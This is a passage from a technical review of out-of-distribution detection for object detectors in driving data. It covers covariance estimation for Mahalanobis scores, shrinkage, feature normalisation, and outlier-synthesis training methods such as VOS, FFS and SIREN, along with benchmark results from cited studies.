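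### One covariance per class

With more than 1,024 objects, a class can have an invertible covariance of its own, but the estimate may still be poor. By chance, the training objects vary too little in some directions, and the inverse gives those directions too much weight. New objects of the same class vary normally there, so they appear too far away. For exactly Gaussian features, with $n$ training objects and $d$ features, the mean squared distance of a new object is

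$$\mathbb E[D^2]=\frac{d\,(n+1)}{n-d-2},\qquad n>d+2,$$

whereas the training objects always average $d$. With 1,024 features, a class with 10,000 training objects gives new objects a mean of 1,141. A class with 2,000 gives them 2,104, so a threshold set on its training objects would reject almost all of its new ones.

Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, measured this effect in simulations with 2,000 features. With 5,000 training samples, they could recognise outliers only beyond a distance of about 62, although the training samples lay at about 45. With 20,000 samples, the limit fell to about 50.

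In another simulation, two classes shared one covariance. With 1,000 training samples per class, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of about 50%, while the local outlier factor (LOF), which compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours, stayed above 80%. The two methods were much closer with 10,000 samples per class. The smaller sample is an extreme case because even the shared estimated covariance is singular. Its rank is at most 1,998, which is the 2,000 samples minus the two estimated means. The outliers were also hard to detect by design. Their shift of 8 units adds 64 to the squared distance, but the squared distance would have a standard deviation of 63 among in-distribution samples even if the covariance were known exactly.

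Maciejewski and colleagues then compared several distances on real image classifiers. The table gives AUROC.

| ID images / OOD images | Euclidean | Diagonal | Tied | One per class | LOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / house numbers | 93.0% | 86.6% | 91.1% | 89.3% | 93.0% |
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 87.4% | 86.3% | 78.2% | 85.9% | 87.2% |
| CIFAR-100 / house numbers | 75.2% | 85.9% | 81.8% | 81.3% | 83.5% |
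| CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | 73.3% | 69.8% | 65.7% | 69.4% | 73.4% |

No distance performs best in every test. The tied covariance, the usual remedy for small classes, performs worst in both tests where the out-of-distribution images resemble the in-distribution ones. Class imbalance cannot explain this result, because the classes in these datasets are the same size.

### Cars determine the shared covariance

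Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, write the tied covariance as an average of the class covariances, weighted by class frequency:

$$\Sigma=\sum_c \frac{N_c}{N}\,\Sigma_c .$$

Suppose 99% of objects are cars and 1% are trains, and along one axis the cars have variance 1 and the trains variance 9. The tied variance is then $0.99\times1+0.01\times9=1.08$. A train 6 units from the train mean, which is two standard deviations for trains, scores $36/1.08\approx33$. It would score 4 with the trains' own variance, so the tied variance makes an ordinary train look like an extreme outlier.

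Weighting the classes equally raises the variance to 5 and lowers the same train's score to 7.2, which reduces the false alarms on trains that frequency weights cause. But an object four car standard deviations from the car mean now scores $16/5=3.2$ instead of 16, so an unknown object there can pass as a car and be missed.

The two estimates differ by a constant factor, so if there were only one axis, moving the threshold would cancel the difference. With many axes it cannot, because equal weighting makes this axis count 4.6 times less relative to an axis on which cars and trains vary equally. Moving the threshold also doesn't make one variance fit both classes. With Gaussian features, a threshold that accepts 95% of all objects on this axis rejects 4.6% of the cars and half of the trains.

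One can also balance the classes by drawing the same number of objects from each, as VOS does with its class queues. Cityscapes has only 168 trains, so drawing 168 objects from each of its eight classes would leave 1,344 objects and a covariance rank of at most 1,336, barely enough for 1,024 features. Reweighting the classes equally keeps all the objects, but the 168 trains then make up an eighth of the weight in the covariance matrix.

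Separate covariances would give the correct distance for both the train and the car-like object, if there were enough data. Comparing classes by distance alone would then be wrong, however, because the Gaussian density also depends on the determinant:

$$-2\log p_c(f)=D_c^2(f)+\log\det\Sigma_c+\text{constant}.$$

Without the determinant term, scoring by distance alone assigns too many objects to classes with large variance. Suppose the variance in each of 1,024 directions is 1 for cars and 9 for trains. A point 6 units from both means then has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 36 from the cars but only 4 from the trains. The determinant term would raise the trains' score by $1024\ln 9\approx2{,}250$ relative to the cars' score.

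### Estimating fewer numbers

Most other remedies simplify the covariance matrix. Let $\lambda_j$ be its eigenvalues, the variances along its principal directions, sorted from largest to smallest. Let $l_j$ be an object's displacement from the class mean along direction $j$. The table shows how each estimate changes the squared distance.

| Estimate | Squared distance |
|---|---|
| Full covariance | $\sum_{j=1}^{d} l_j^2/\lambda_j$ |
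| Pseudo-inverse | $\sum_{j:\lambda_j>0} l_j^2/\lambda_j$ |
| Low rank | $\sum_{j\le k} l_j^2/\lambda_j$ |
| Diagonal | $\sum_{i=1}^{d}(f_i-\mu_i)^2/\sigma_i^2$ |
| Shrinkage | $\sum_{j=1}^{d} l_j^2/\big((1-\rho)\lambda_j+\rho m\big)$ |

The pseudo-inverse ignores every direction with zero estimated variance. With 200 objects and 1,024 features, an unknown object could be arbitrarily far from the class mean in any of 825 directions and still have a distance of zero. A low-rank form also drops directions with small positive variances, and the engineer has to choose how many directions to keep.

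A diagonal covariance keeps only the variance $\sigma_i^2$ of each feature, so it requires 1,024 numbers for 1,024 features. *IGEOOD* (Gomes, Alberge and colleagues, 2022) uses one diagonal matrix for all classes. A diagonal matrix ignores correlations between features. Suppose two features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.9. With the full covariance, the squared distance from the mean is 4.2 for the point (2, 2), which fits the correlation, and 80 for (2, −2), which doesn't. With the diagonal covariance, it is 8 for both.

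Shrinkage mixes the estimated matrix with a multiple of the identity, $\hat\Sigma=(1-\rho)\Sigma+\rho m I$, where $m$ is the average variance. For example, with $\rho=0.1$, variances of 1.99 and 0.01 along two directions become 1.891 and 0.109. A one-unit displacement along the narrow direction then adds 9.2 to the squared distance instead of 100, while the same displacement along the wide direction still adds about 0.5. Shrinkage thus mainly reduces the influence of directions whose variance may be small only by chance.

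The Ledoit–Wolf method, which PLUM uses, computes $\rho$ from the data. With $x_i$ as the deviation of object $i$ from its class mean,

$$\rho=\frac{\min(\bar\beta^2,\delta^2)}{\delta^2},\qquad \delta^2=\lVert\Sigma-mI\rVert_F^2,\qquad \bar\beta^2=\frac1{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^n\lVert x_ix_i^\top-\Sigma\rVert_F^2 .$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The ratio estimates how much of the matrix's departure from $mI$ is sampling noise, and the shrinkage is stronger when that share is larger.

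*Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (Talur, Smirnov and Missault, 2023) compared these estimates on chatbot requests, using 768 features. With five examples of each known kind of request, 60 in all, AUROC was 85.1% with the pseudo-inverse, 93.9% with a diagonal matrix, 94.3% with Ledoit–Wolf and 94.4% with $\rho$ fixed at 0.1. Estimating the covariance from about 30,000 requests, without retraining the network, raised AUROC to 98.9%, so the features were good enough. Shrinkage had recovered about two-thirds of the AUROC lost to the poor covariance estimate. With 1,500 examples from another dataset, the pseudo-inverse and Ledoit–Wolf both reached 96%.

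The benefit of shrinkage therefore depends on how many examples there are per feature. *Data Invariants to Understand Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reports that shrinkage had little effect on its image-anomaly detector. Shrinkage also doesn't correct the imbalance between classes. If cars dominate the tied covariance, they also dominate $m$, and trains and cars still share the same matrix.

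Atypical training features can also distort the estimate. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) illustrates how training outliers can stretch the covariance towards OOD points, which reduces those points' distances. A detector's false detections could have this effect. A robust estimator is less sensitive to outliers, but it is not an easy fix. In simulations by Maciejewski and colleagues, it gave new ID samples even larger distances than the ordinary estimate did.

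### Normalising the feature length

Even a perfect estimate of the tied covariance does not help much if the features are far from Gaussian. Müller and Hein trace many failures of Mahalanobis scoring to the length, or norm, of the feature vector. High-dimensional Gaussian features would have nearly constant length within a class. In SwinV2-B, a large image classifier, lengths varied widely within and between classes, and short vectors had small Mahalanobis distances whether the image was ID or OOD. They therefore replace every feature vector $f$ with $f/\lVert f\rVert_2$ before computing the means, the covariance and the score.

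On NINCO, a set of OOD images checked to exclude known classes, this reduced the share that SwinV2-B accepted from 58.2% to 31.3%, with the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images. Across 44 classifiers and five OOD datasets, the average share fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. Three classifiers got worse, including a standard ResNet-50, the type of backbone PLUM uses, but its share rose only from 49.5% to 52.0%, and the larger ResNets improved.

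Normalisation also made the class variances more alike. Müller and Hein found that the rejected ID images came from 634 of the 1,000 classes before normalisation and 728 afterwards. With 50 test images per class, rejecting 5% at random would affect about 920 classes, so the false alarms were still concentrated in some classes.

Feature length can also depend on how common a class is. Peng, Chen and Gu (2026), in *Is Complex Training Necessary for Long-Tailed OOD Detection?*, found average lengths 1.13 to 1.49 times as large for rare classes as for common ones. They used versions of CIFAR with deliberately unequal classes. For a network trained without example outliers, they compared four Mahalanobis scores by average AUROC:

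| Features | Covariance | Unequal CIFAR-10 | Unequal CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One per class | 46.5% | 50.4% |
| Original | Pooled | 45.4% | 54.8% |
| Normalised | One per class | 77.7% | 72.0% |
| Normalised | Pooled, with $\lambda I$ added | 85.7% | 78.4% |

The term $\lambda I$, with a small positive $\lambda$, makes the matrix invertible. Normalisation brings most of the improvement, and pooling helps much more after normalisation than before it. The energy score reached 85.1% and 73.4% on the same network. However, pooling reduced AUROC from 74.1% to 70.2% on another network trained on the unequal CIFAR-10, even with normalised features.

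Peng and colleagues report a single AUROC across all known classes, so their tables do not show whether rare classes still had more false alarms. Normalisation removes differences in the length of feature vectors but not in their direction, and *MARVEL* (2026) describes rare-class features as sparse and biased towards the directions of common classes.

### Subtracting a background distance

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, address unknowns that resemble known classes. They fit a second Gaussian to all the training features, ignoring the labels, and subtract the squared distance to it:

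$$D_{\text{rel}}^2(f)=\min_c\big[D_c^2(f)-D_0^2(f)\big].$$

Here $D_0^2$ is the squared distance to the mean $\mu_0$ of all the features, computed with their overall covariance $\Sigma_0$. Up to a constant, the relative distance is a log-likelihood ratio between the background and the nearest class.

On a CIFAR-100 classifier tested with CIFAR-10 images, the OOD images were farther away mainly in the 120 directions with the largest variances. The other directions contributed similar amounts for ID and OOD images, which obscured the difference. Subtracting the background distance to get the relative distance raised AUROC from 74.9% to 81.0%. This advantage often disappeared when a large pretrained network was fine-tuned on the ID data. For example, with a vision transformer, the ordinary distance reached 94.4% and the relative distance 93.1%. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) links a similar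 problem, in which the useful signal lies in high-variance directions, to limits on what shrinkage can fix.

The subtraction can also remove useful evidence. The overall covariance is

$$\Sigma_0=\Sigma+\sum_c\frac{N_c}{N}(\mu_c-\mu_0)(\mu_c-\mu_0)^\top ,$$

and with $K$ classes the added sum has rank at most $K-1$. Everything else in the two distances cancels, so for a ten-class driving detector the relative distance depends on at most nine linear combinations of the features. In the earlier example, with class means at (−3, 0) and (3, 0) and variances of 9 and 1 along the two axes, the ordinary squared distance rose from 0 at (3, 0) to 900 at (3, 30). The background variance along the first axis is 9 + 9 = 18, so the squared background distances are 0.5 and 900.5, and the relative distance is −0.5 at both points. It thus gives up the main advantage that feature densities have over scores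 computed from the logits.

It also changes the scores around rare classes. Suppose the train mean lies 10 units from the car mean in the one-axis example, which makes the background variance 2.07. The train that scored 33 now scores −89, so it raises no false alarm. But a threshold of 2, which rejects about 3% of cars, would also accept unknown objects up to 26 units beyond the train mean. The background model is fitted mostly to cars, so objects on the trains' side are even less likely under it than under the train class.

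### Why a million pixels are not a million samples

A segmenter produces over 10,000 feature vectors per image, or about 30 million for the 2,975 Cityscapes training images. The effective sample size is smaller because neighbouring vectors describe overlapping patches, and all the vectors from one train share its paint and lighting. *Efficacy of Pixel-Level OOD Detection for Semantic Segmentation* (2019) fits one covariance per class to the vectors from all locations, with class means that vary by position.

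A standard formula for clustered samples shows the effect. If each object supplies $m$ vectors, and the terms being averaged have a correlation of $r$ within an object, then $n$ vectors are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)r}$$

independent ones. With 168 trains, 1,000 vectors per train and $r=0.5$, the 168,000 vectors are worth about 336. Taking more vectors from the same trains would barely raise this number, whereas adding more trains would.

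The matrix may still have full rank, so the software can invert it without raising an error. Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage does not correct for this dependence either. Copying every vector ten times adds no information and leaves $\Sigma$ unchanged, but it divides $\bar\beta^2$ by ten, so shrinkage weakens even though the estimate is no better. Sampling only a few positions from each object reduces this error.

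### Few results for rare driving classes

Little evidence exists on how density scores treat rare classes in driving data. Lee, Park and Kang report false alarms by box size and border contact but not by class. They estimate class statistics for 2,048 features from about 5,000 BDD100K images, which would contain about 214 motorcycles and 323 riders at the dataset's average rate.

Other driving studies remove the rarest classes before testing. *SalienDet* (2023) excludes trains from BDD100K, as does the study of backbone architectures. *Prediction Accuracy & Reliability* (2024) removes trains and riders and merges bicycles with motorcycles. These choices make detectors easier to compare but leave out the classes whose covariances are hardest to estimate.

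Overall metrics would barely change if the score failed on these classes. The BDD100K validation set contains 452 motorcycles among about 185,500 labelled objects. If a score went from accepting every motorcycle to rejecting every one, the overall false-alarm rate would rise by only a quarter of a percentage point.

An engineer could limit false alarms on rare classes by using PLUM's ranking method to set a separate threshold for each predicted class. This would require at least 19 reference objects per class for a false-alarm rate of 5%, and 99 for 1%. But if ordinary trains have large distances, their threshold must be high, so an unknown object that the detector labels "train" would also be less likely to be flagged.

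## Does training a detector on synthetic outlier features help?

Most of the scores so far don't change the detector's weights, so they depend on how ordinary training arranges its features. Virtual outlier synthesis (VOS) changes the training. As the detector learns, Du and colleagues fit Gaussians to the features of known objects, draw unlikely samples from them, and train the detector to give these virtual outliers higher energy than real objects. The method requires no images of unknown objects.

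### How VOS works

VOS uses the 1,024 features just before Faster R-CNN's classification layer. For each class, it keeps a queue of feature vectors from labelled objects, 1,000 per class for PASCAL-VOC and 300 for BDD100K. Each training step adds new vectors and discards the same number of old ones, because an object's features change as the network learns. From the queues, VOS computes the class means $\hat\mu_k$ and the tied covariance $\hat\Sigma$ with the same formulas as the Mahalanobis score. Du and colleagues chose the shorter queue for BDD100K because some of its classes have few objects. But BDD100K has fewer than 300 labelled trains, so a full queue for that class must contain more than one vector from some trains.

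VOS then draws 10,000 vectors from each class's Gaussian $\mathcal N(\hat\mu_k,\hat\Sigma)$ and keeps only the one with the lowest density. Keeping the ten lowest-density vectors lowered AUROC from 83.4% to 74.3% in a tuning test that used PASCAL-VOC photographs with added speckle noise as OOD images.

Each virtual outlier passes through the classification layer like a real feature vector and receives logits $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_K$. For real and virtual vectors alike, VOS computes a weighted energy:

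$$E=-\log\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,e^{\ell_k}.$$

Since $w_k e^{\ell_k}=e^{\ell_k+\log w_k}$, a weight of 2 adds 0.69 to the logit of class $k$ in the energy but does not change the class probabilities. The detector learns the weights because some classes are much more common than others. Equal weights would put common and rare classes on the same energy scale even if their logits typically differed. On BDD100K with MS-COCO as the OOD data, learned weights raised AUROC from 85.4% to 86.9%, while on PASCAL-VOC they made almost no difference.

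The learned weights rose with the number of training objects per class. This may work against rare classes, since a motorcycle then has a higher energy than a car with the same logit. The published results don't include false-alarm rates by class, which would show whether this happens.

A small network $\phi$ with one hidden layer turns the energy into a single number, which enters a logistic loss:

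$$\mathcal L_{\text{unc}}=\mathbb E_{v}\big[\log(1+e^{-\phi(E(v))})\big]+\mathbb E_{x}\big[\log(1+e^{\phi(E(x))})\big].$$

The first average runs over virtual outliers $v$ and the second over real objects $x$. For example, if $\phi$ is 2, the loss is 0.13 for a virtual outlier and 2.13 for a real object. Training therefore pushes $\phi$ up for virtual outliers and down for real objects.

The total loss is the detector's usual classification and box losses plus 0.1 times $\mathcal L_{\text{unc}}$. Du and colleagues add this term only for the last third of training, because earlier features do not separate the classes well enough to fit Gaussians. Raising the weight on $\mathcal L_{\text{unc}}$ from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the detector's mean average precision (mAP) on boxes of known classes from 48.7% to 36.4%.

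VOS uses its Gaussian density model and sampling only during training. At test time, its score is $1/(1+e^{\phi(E)})$, the estimated probability that the object is known. This score depends only on the logits, so feature changes that do not affect the last layer's output still cannot affect the score.

### Gains on the standard benchmark

The next table compares VOS with two scores that need no retraining. All three use Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone. Each cell gives FPR95, here the share of OOD detections that are classified as known, followed by AUROC.

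| Score | PASCAL-VOC / MS-COCO | PASCAL-VOC / OpenImages | BDD100K / MS-COCO | BDD100K / OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 96.5%, 59.3% | 96.3%, 57.4% | 57.7%, 84.9% | 60.2%, 86.9% |
| Energy score | 56.9%, 83.7% | 58.7%, 83.0% | 60.1%, 77.5% | 55.0%, 79.6% |
| VOS | 47.5%, 88.7% | 51.3%, 85.2% | 44.3%, 86.9% | 35.5%, 88.5% |

VOS clearly improves on the energy score and hardly changes the detector's mAP on known classes (48.9% instead of 48.7% on PASCAL-VOC, 31.3% instead of 31.2% on BDD100K). Its advantage over the Mahalanobis distance is less certain on driving data. VOS lowers FPR95 by 13 and 25 points there, but it raises AUROC by less than two points, about as much as its own results varied between three training runs. When Lee, Park and Kang reran the benchmark, the Mahalanobis distance had the higher AUROC with BDD100K as ID data and MS-COCO as OOD data.

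Montoya and colleagues found known objects among the OOD images, including people, some labelled and some not, and dining tables, which are a PASCAL-VOC class. The benchmark counts it as an error when a method scores one of these people as familiar, so small differences between methods mean little. Retraining also changes the test, because a detector trained with VOS draws boxes around more of the unknown objects than an unmodified one does.

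Du and colleagues compared several other sources of outliers, with PASCAL-VOC as ID data and MS-COCO as OOD data:

| Outliers used in training | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None (energy score) | 83.7% |
| Images from a generative network | 83.7% |
| Blends of two known objects | 61.2–64.0% |
| Features of known objects plus noise | 66.7–68.0% |
| Background proposals | 63.5–77.3% |
| Pure Gaussian noise as features | 86.0% |
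| VOS | 88.7% |

Training on badly chosen outliers is worse than training on none, as blended objects, noisy copies of known features and background proposals all lowered AUROC. This is probably because they resemble known objects too closely, which is the explanation Du and colleagues give for the background proposals. Pure noise, which is unrelated to the detector's classes, still achieved almost half of VOS's gain over the energy score. Outlier exposure with real images from OpenImages reached an AUROC of 90.2%, only slightly higher than VOS.

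### Outliers that belong to another class

VOS checks the density of each sample only under the class that produced it. Kumar, Šegvić and colleagues (2023) object in *Normalizing Flow based Feature Synthesis for Outlier-Aware Object Detection* that a sample unlikely under one class may be likely under another. In the earlier example, two classes have means at (−3, 0) and (3, 0) and a variance of 9 along the first axis. The point (6, 0) lies three standard deviations from the left-hand mean, so VOS could select it as an outlier. But it lies only one standard deviation from the right-hand mean, so training on it would raise the energy of ordinary members of the right-hand class.

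The problem is worse when the classes are closer together. For two Gaussian classes with 1,024 features and a shared covariance, about 18% of VOS's outliers would be more likely under the other class if the means were two standard deviations apart, and about 0.3% if they were six apart. Similar classes such as trucks and buses are therefore more at risk than dissimilar ones such as cars and traffic lights.

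Kumar and colleagues' alternative, Flow Feature Synthesis (FFS), replaces the separate Gaussians with one normalizing flow, trained alongside the detector on the features of all known classes. After a set number of iterations, FFS draws points from the flow's standard Gaussian and runs the flow backwards to turn them into feature vectors. It computes their exact densities with the change-of-variables formula and keeps the least likely vector. Because this density covers all classes, a feature vector typical of trucks no longer counts as an outlier just because it is unlikely for a bus. FFS then uses the weighted energy and logistic loss much as VOS does.

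Drawing more candidates helped at first, because the least likely one then lay farther outside the known features. Beyond a certain number, performance fell, and Kumar and colleagues suggest that the selected vectors were then too far away to mark the boundary. They also tried moving samples toward lower density until they were, on average, as unlikely as the least likely known object, but this did worse than selecting the least likely candidate.

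To test their objection directly, they built VOS+, which discards any virtual outlier that is more likely under another class. The table shows results with PASCAL-VOC as ID data and the stronger RegNetX backbone.

| Method | MS-COCO: FPR95 | MS-COCO: AUROC | OpenImages: FPR95 | OpenImages: AUROC | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOS | 48.2% | 89.0% | 52.7% | 86.0% | 2.43 h |
| VOS+ | 45.6% | 89.4% | 48.0% | 87.2% | 7.38 h |
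| FFS | 44.2% | 89.7% | 45.1% | 88.3% | 2.18 h |

VOS+ achieves nearly two-thirds of FFS's reduction in FPR95, which supports the objection. The evidence for the flow itself is weaker. Kumar and colleagues tried four flow designs with MS-COCO as OOD data, and only the one they adopted, Glow, beat VOS in AUROC. The other three scored between 88.4% and 89.0%. Since they compared the designs on a test set, the gain on MS-COCO may partly come from choosing the design that did best there. The gain on OpenImages is larger and more convincing.

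FFS was also tested with BDD100K as ID data and unknown objects from nuImages, another driving dataset. Its AUROC was 77.5%, compared with 69.4% for the energy score and 76.6% for STUD, a method that takes its outliers from video frames. At the threshold that accepts 95% of known objects, FFS still accepted 77% of the unknown ones. This comparison did not include VOS, but with the same backbone VOS had reached AUROCs of 89.1% and 92.1% on BDD100K when the unknown objects came from general photo collections. The unknown classes differ too, but the gap suggests that unknown objects in street scenes are much harder to detect.

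### Shaping the features without outliers

Du, Gozum and colleagues (2022), in *SIREN*, use no outliers at all. They train the detector so that its features follow a simple distribution, which then serves as the density model. A small added network projects the features of each object to a vector $r$ of length one, with 16 dimensions for PASCAL-VOC and 64 for BDD100K. These vectors lie on the surface of a sphere, where each class $c$ has a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the counterpart of a round Gaussian for directions:

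$$p_c(r)=Z_d(\kappa_c)\,\exp(\kappa_c\,\mu_c^\top r).$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the central direction of the class, $\kappa_c$ sets how tightly the class clusters around it, and $Z_d(\kappa_c)$ makes the density integrate to one. With $\kappa_c=10$, the density in the central direction is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times the density at a right angle to it. For an object of class $y$, the training loss is

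$$\mathcal L=-\log\frac{p_y(r)}{\sum_c p_c(r)},$$

which pulls the vector towards its own class direction and away from the others. The detector learns a separate $\kappa_c$ for each class and updates $\mu_c$ as a running average, so there is no covariance matrix to estimate or invert. A new object's score is either its highest density under any class or its distance to the tenth-nearest training vector.

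The table gives AUROC on Deformable DETR.

| Score | PASCAL-VOC / MS-COCO | PASCAL-VOC / OpenImages | BDD100K / MS-COCO | BDD100K / OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 50.3% | 49.1% | 76.8% | 78.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 62.2% | 59.6% | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| VOS | 54.4% | 52.8% | 77.3% | 76.6% |
| SIREN with class densities | 76.1% | 71.1% | 80.1% | 79.8% |
| SIREN with nearest neighbours | 78.2% | 74.9% | 86.6% | 89.0% |

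VOS does little better than the plain Mahalanobis distance here. Du, Gozum and colleagues attribute this to the irregular features of the transformer's decoder, which a Gaussian fits badly. Even after SIREN's training, nearest-neighbour scoring outperforms scoring with von Mises–Fisher densities, so the features probably do not fully follow the distribution that the training is meant to produce.

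However, training on the decoder's features may not be the best remedy. On PASCAL-VOC, Lee, Park and Kang's backbone features reached 92.9% within strata without retraining.

Changing only the score also comes close to VOS on Faster R-CNN. Du (2025) reports in *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* that nearest-neighbour scoring on an unmodified PASCAL-VOC detector reached 87.1% on MS-COCO and 84.5% on OpenImages. VOS reached 88.7% and 85.2% but took 4.3 hours to train instead of 2.1. SIREN with nearest-neighbour scoring reached 89.7% and 88.8% in 2.1 hours. On BDD100K, nearest-neighbour scoring beat VOS in Lee, Park and Kang's rerun. Much of VOS's apparent benefit therefore depends on the score it is compared with.

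### Known and unknown objects from one dataset

Lee, Park and Kang's checks showed that a score can do well on the standard benchmark partly by recognising the dataset. Caldarella, Ricci and Aljundi (2023), in *Incremental Object-Based Novelty Detection with Feedback Loop*, tested VOS for this effect with Faster R-CNN detectors trained on PASCAL-VOC. They first used the usual setup, with known objects from PASCAL-VOC and unknown ones from MS-COCO. They then took both from MS-COCO, whose 80 classes include all 20 PASCAL-VOC classes.

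| Score | Known from PASCAL-VOC: FPR95 | Known from PASCAL-VOC: AUROC | Known from MS-COCO: FPR95 | Known from MS-COCO: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 74.3% | 78.5% | 81.6% | 74.1% |
| Energy score | 64.3% | 77.6% | 70.1% | 76.0% |
| Highest logit | 63.9% | 77.7% | 69.6% | 76.0% |
| VOS | 49.1% | 87.5% | 81.7% | 74.4% |

VOS leads the next-best score by nine points of AUROC in the usual test, where known objects come from PASCAL-VOC and unknown objects from MS-COCO. When the known objects also come from MS-COCO, VOS trails the energy score by 1.5 points of AUROC, and its FPR95 is 12 points worse than that of the highest logit. This change lowers VOS's AUROC by 13 points and the energy score's by less than two. Since the unknown objects come from MS-COCO in both tests, VOS evidently scores known objects in MS-COCO photographs as much more novel than known objects in PASCAL-VOC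 photographs.

This is strong evidence that the usual test overstates how well VOS recognises new classes, but the second test does not isolate that ability either. The detector was trained on PASCAL-VOC, so even the known objects in the second test come from an unfamiliar dataset. The result is still relevant in practice, because a car entering a new city also meets new objects and new surroundings together. To measure recognition of new classes alone, one could hide some classes of a single dataset during training, as Miller and colleagues did for GMM-Det.

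The detector's features could already be used to separate known from unknown objects fairly well. Caldarella and colleagues also trained a small classifier on the features of real known and unknown objects from MS-COCO, and it reached an AUROC of about 90% without any change to the detector.

### Do virtual outliers resemble real unknown objects?

With two features, the least likely of 10,000 samples from a fitted Gaussian typically lies more than four standard deviations from the mean, so it looks like a good outlier in a two-dimensional drawing. With 1,024 features, the squared distances cluster around 1,024, and the largest of 10,000 is only about 1,200. The selected outlier is thus about 8% farther from the class mean than an ordinary sample (34.7 against 32).

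On BDD100K, errors in the covariance would matter more than this 8%. The ten queues hold a total of 3,000 vectors. If the vectors were independent and exactly Gaussian, the formula from the previous section would give new known objects an average squared distance of roughly 1,560, which would put them farther out than the virtual outliers.

The difference is also hard to see in the logits, which are linear functions of the features. The extra 8% is spread over all 1,024 directions, so a virtual outlier's logits deviate from the class average only about 8% more than an ordinary sample's. If known objects followed the fitted Gaussian, even an ideal test based on the 20 PASCAL-VOC logits would distinguish them from virtual outliers with an AUROC of only about 64%.

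VOS nevertheless improves on the energy score, so its training probably relies on ways real features differ from a Gaussian. For example, the usual Faster R-CNN head sets negative activations to zero, while Gaussian samples are often negative. This would also help explain why pure noise works almost half as well as VOS.

Du and colleagues support their choice with a plot in which the virtual outliers for "person" surround the features of real people. The plot reduces 1,024 dimensions to two with UMAP, which does not preserve distances, and it includes no real unknown objects. Kumar and colleagues found that the densities of known objects, background patches and synthetic outliers overlapped much more under VOS's Gaussians than under their flow.

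Later methods make the outliers more varied or more realistic. For image classifiers, *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) models each class on the sphere with a kernel density estimate. This estimate combines many small von Mises–Fisher distributions and can fit irregular shapes better than a single Gaussian.

Du argues that feature-space outliers lack the variety and fine detail of images. His method, Dream-OOD, selects unlikely points in a feature space linked to text and turns them into pictures with the image generator Stable Diffusion. On a classifier with 100 ImageNet classes, it raised average AUROC from 90.0% with VOS to 92.0%, and on CIFAR-100 from 79.5% to 90.2%. Realistic pictures of other classes were less useful than pictures close to the known classes. When Du generated pictures from the names of 900 other ImageNet classes,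 AUROC was only 87.8%, lower than with VOS.

In object detection, *Dream-Box* (Isaac-Medina and Breckon, 2025) uses Stable Diffusion to repaint the area inside an object's box as something similar to a known object but abnormal. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues, 2026) paints objects such as animals and household items into driving images and trains the detector to detect them as an additional class. For VOS's feature-space outliers, an additional class had worked less well than the logistic loss.

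Ilyas and colleagues also tested whether the painted objects must match the unknown objects in the test images. Of the 90 kinds they painted, 20 occurred in those images. Removing those 20 from training lowered the average precision for boxes of unknown objects by at most 1.5 points on three road datasets. Removing 20 kinds that did not occur there lowered it by at most 0.5 points. With a different detector, removing either group lowered it by about four points on one of the datasets. A varied set of outliers therefore seems to matter more than a close match to the real unknown objects, and Ilyas and colleagues found that accurate boxes and labels matter even more.

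Painted objects can also train a detector to place boxes around unknown objects. VOS cannot do this because it adds its virtual outliers, which are feature vectors, after the proposal stage, so they only affect how the detector scores objects it has already found. When Ilyas and colleagues retrained VOS on nuImages, it detected very few road obstacles.

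## What happens to unknown objects the detector never boxes?

A detector can fail on an unknown object by boxing it and giving it a known label, as it did with the moose, or by drawing no box at all. A feature-density score may catch the mislabelled object, but it will miss the ignored one because there is no box to score.

### How training turns unknown objects into background

The annotators of BDD100K drew boxes only around objects of ten classes. Suppose a training image also shows a dog on the pavement. The reference boxes over the dog overlap no labelled box, so the proposal network learns to give them low objectness. If the network still proposes a box on the dog, the head learns to classify it as "background". The detector then tends to treat other unlabelled objects that look similar as background too.

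The confidence threshold removes many of the surviving proposals. Lee, Park and Kang used a threshold of 0.40 for the BDD100K detector. Suppose the head gives a proposal on an unknown animal a probability of 0.7 for background, 0.2 for pedestrian and 0.1 for everything else. The detector discards the proposal because 0.2 is below 0.40. The 1,024 features the head computed for it may be very unusual, but the standard procedure scores only detections that pass the threshold.

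Ilyas and colleagues used their painted outliers, which normally serve as training examples of an additional class, to measure the effect of unlabelled objects. When they removed the labels from 2,741 of these objects but left the objects in the training images, average precision (AP) for boxes on RoadAnomaly, a set of web images with unusual objects, fell from 26.0% to 20.0%. When they removed the objects as well, AP was 25.8%. The drop therefore came almost entirely from training on visible objects without labels.

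Real driving data contains unknown objects too. He, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in YOLO-based Object Detection Models*, ran a detector that recognises more than 500 classes on the 10,000 BDD100K test images. The detector found objects outside the ten BDD100K classes in 16.5% of the images. A similar share of the training images probably contains such objects.

### How many unknown objects get no box?

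Montoya and colleagues found that, on the standard benchmark, Faster R-CNN trained on BDD100K detected nothing in 59% of the OpenImages photographs and 45% of the MS-COCO ones. Training with VOS lowered these shares only to 54% and 40%. With PASCAL-VOC as the ID dataset, the detector trained without VOS found nothing in 27% and 36% of the photographs, respectively.

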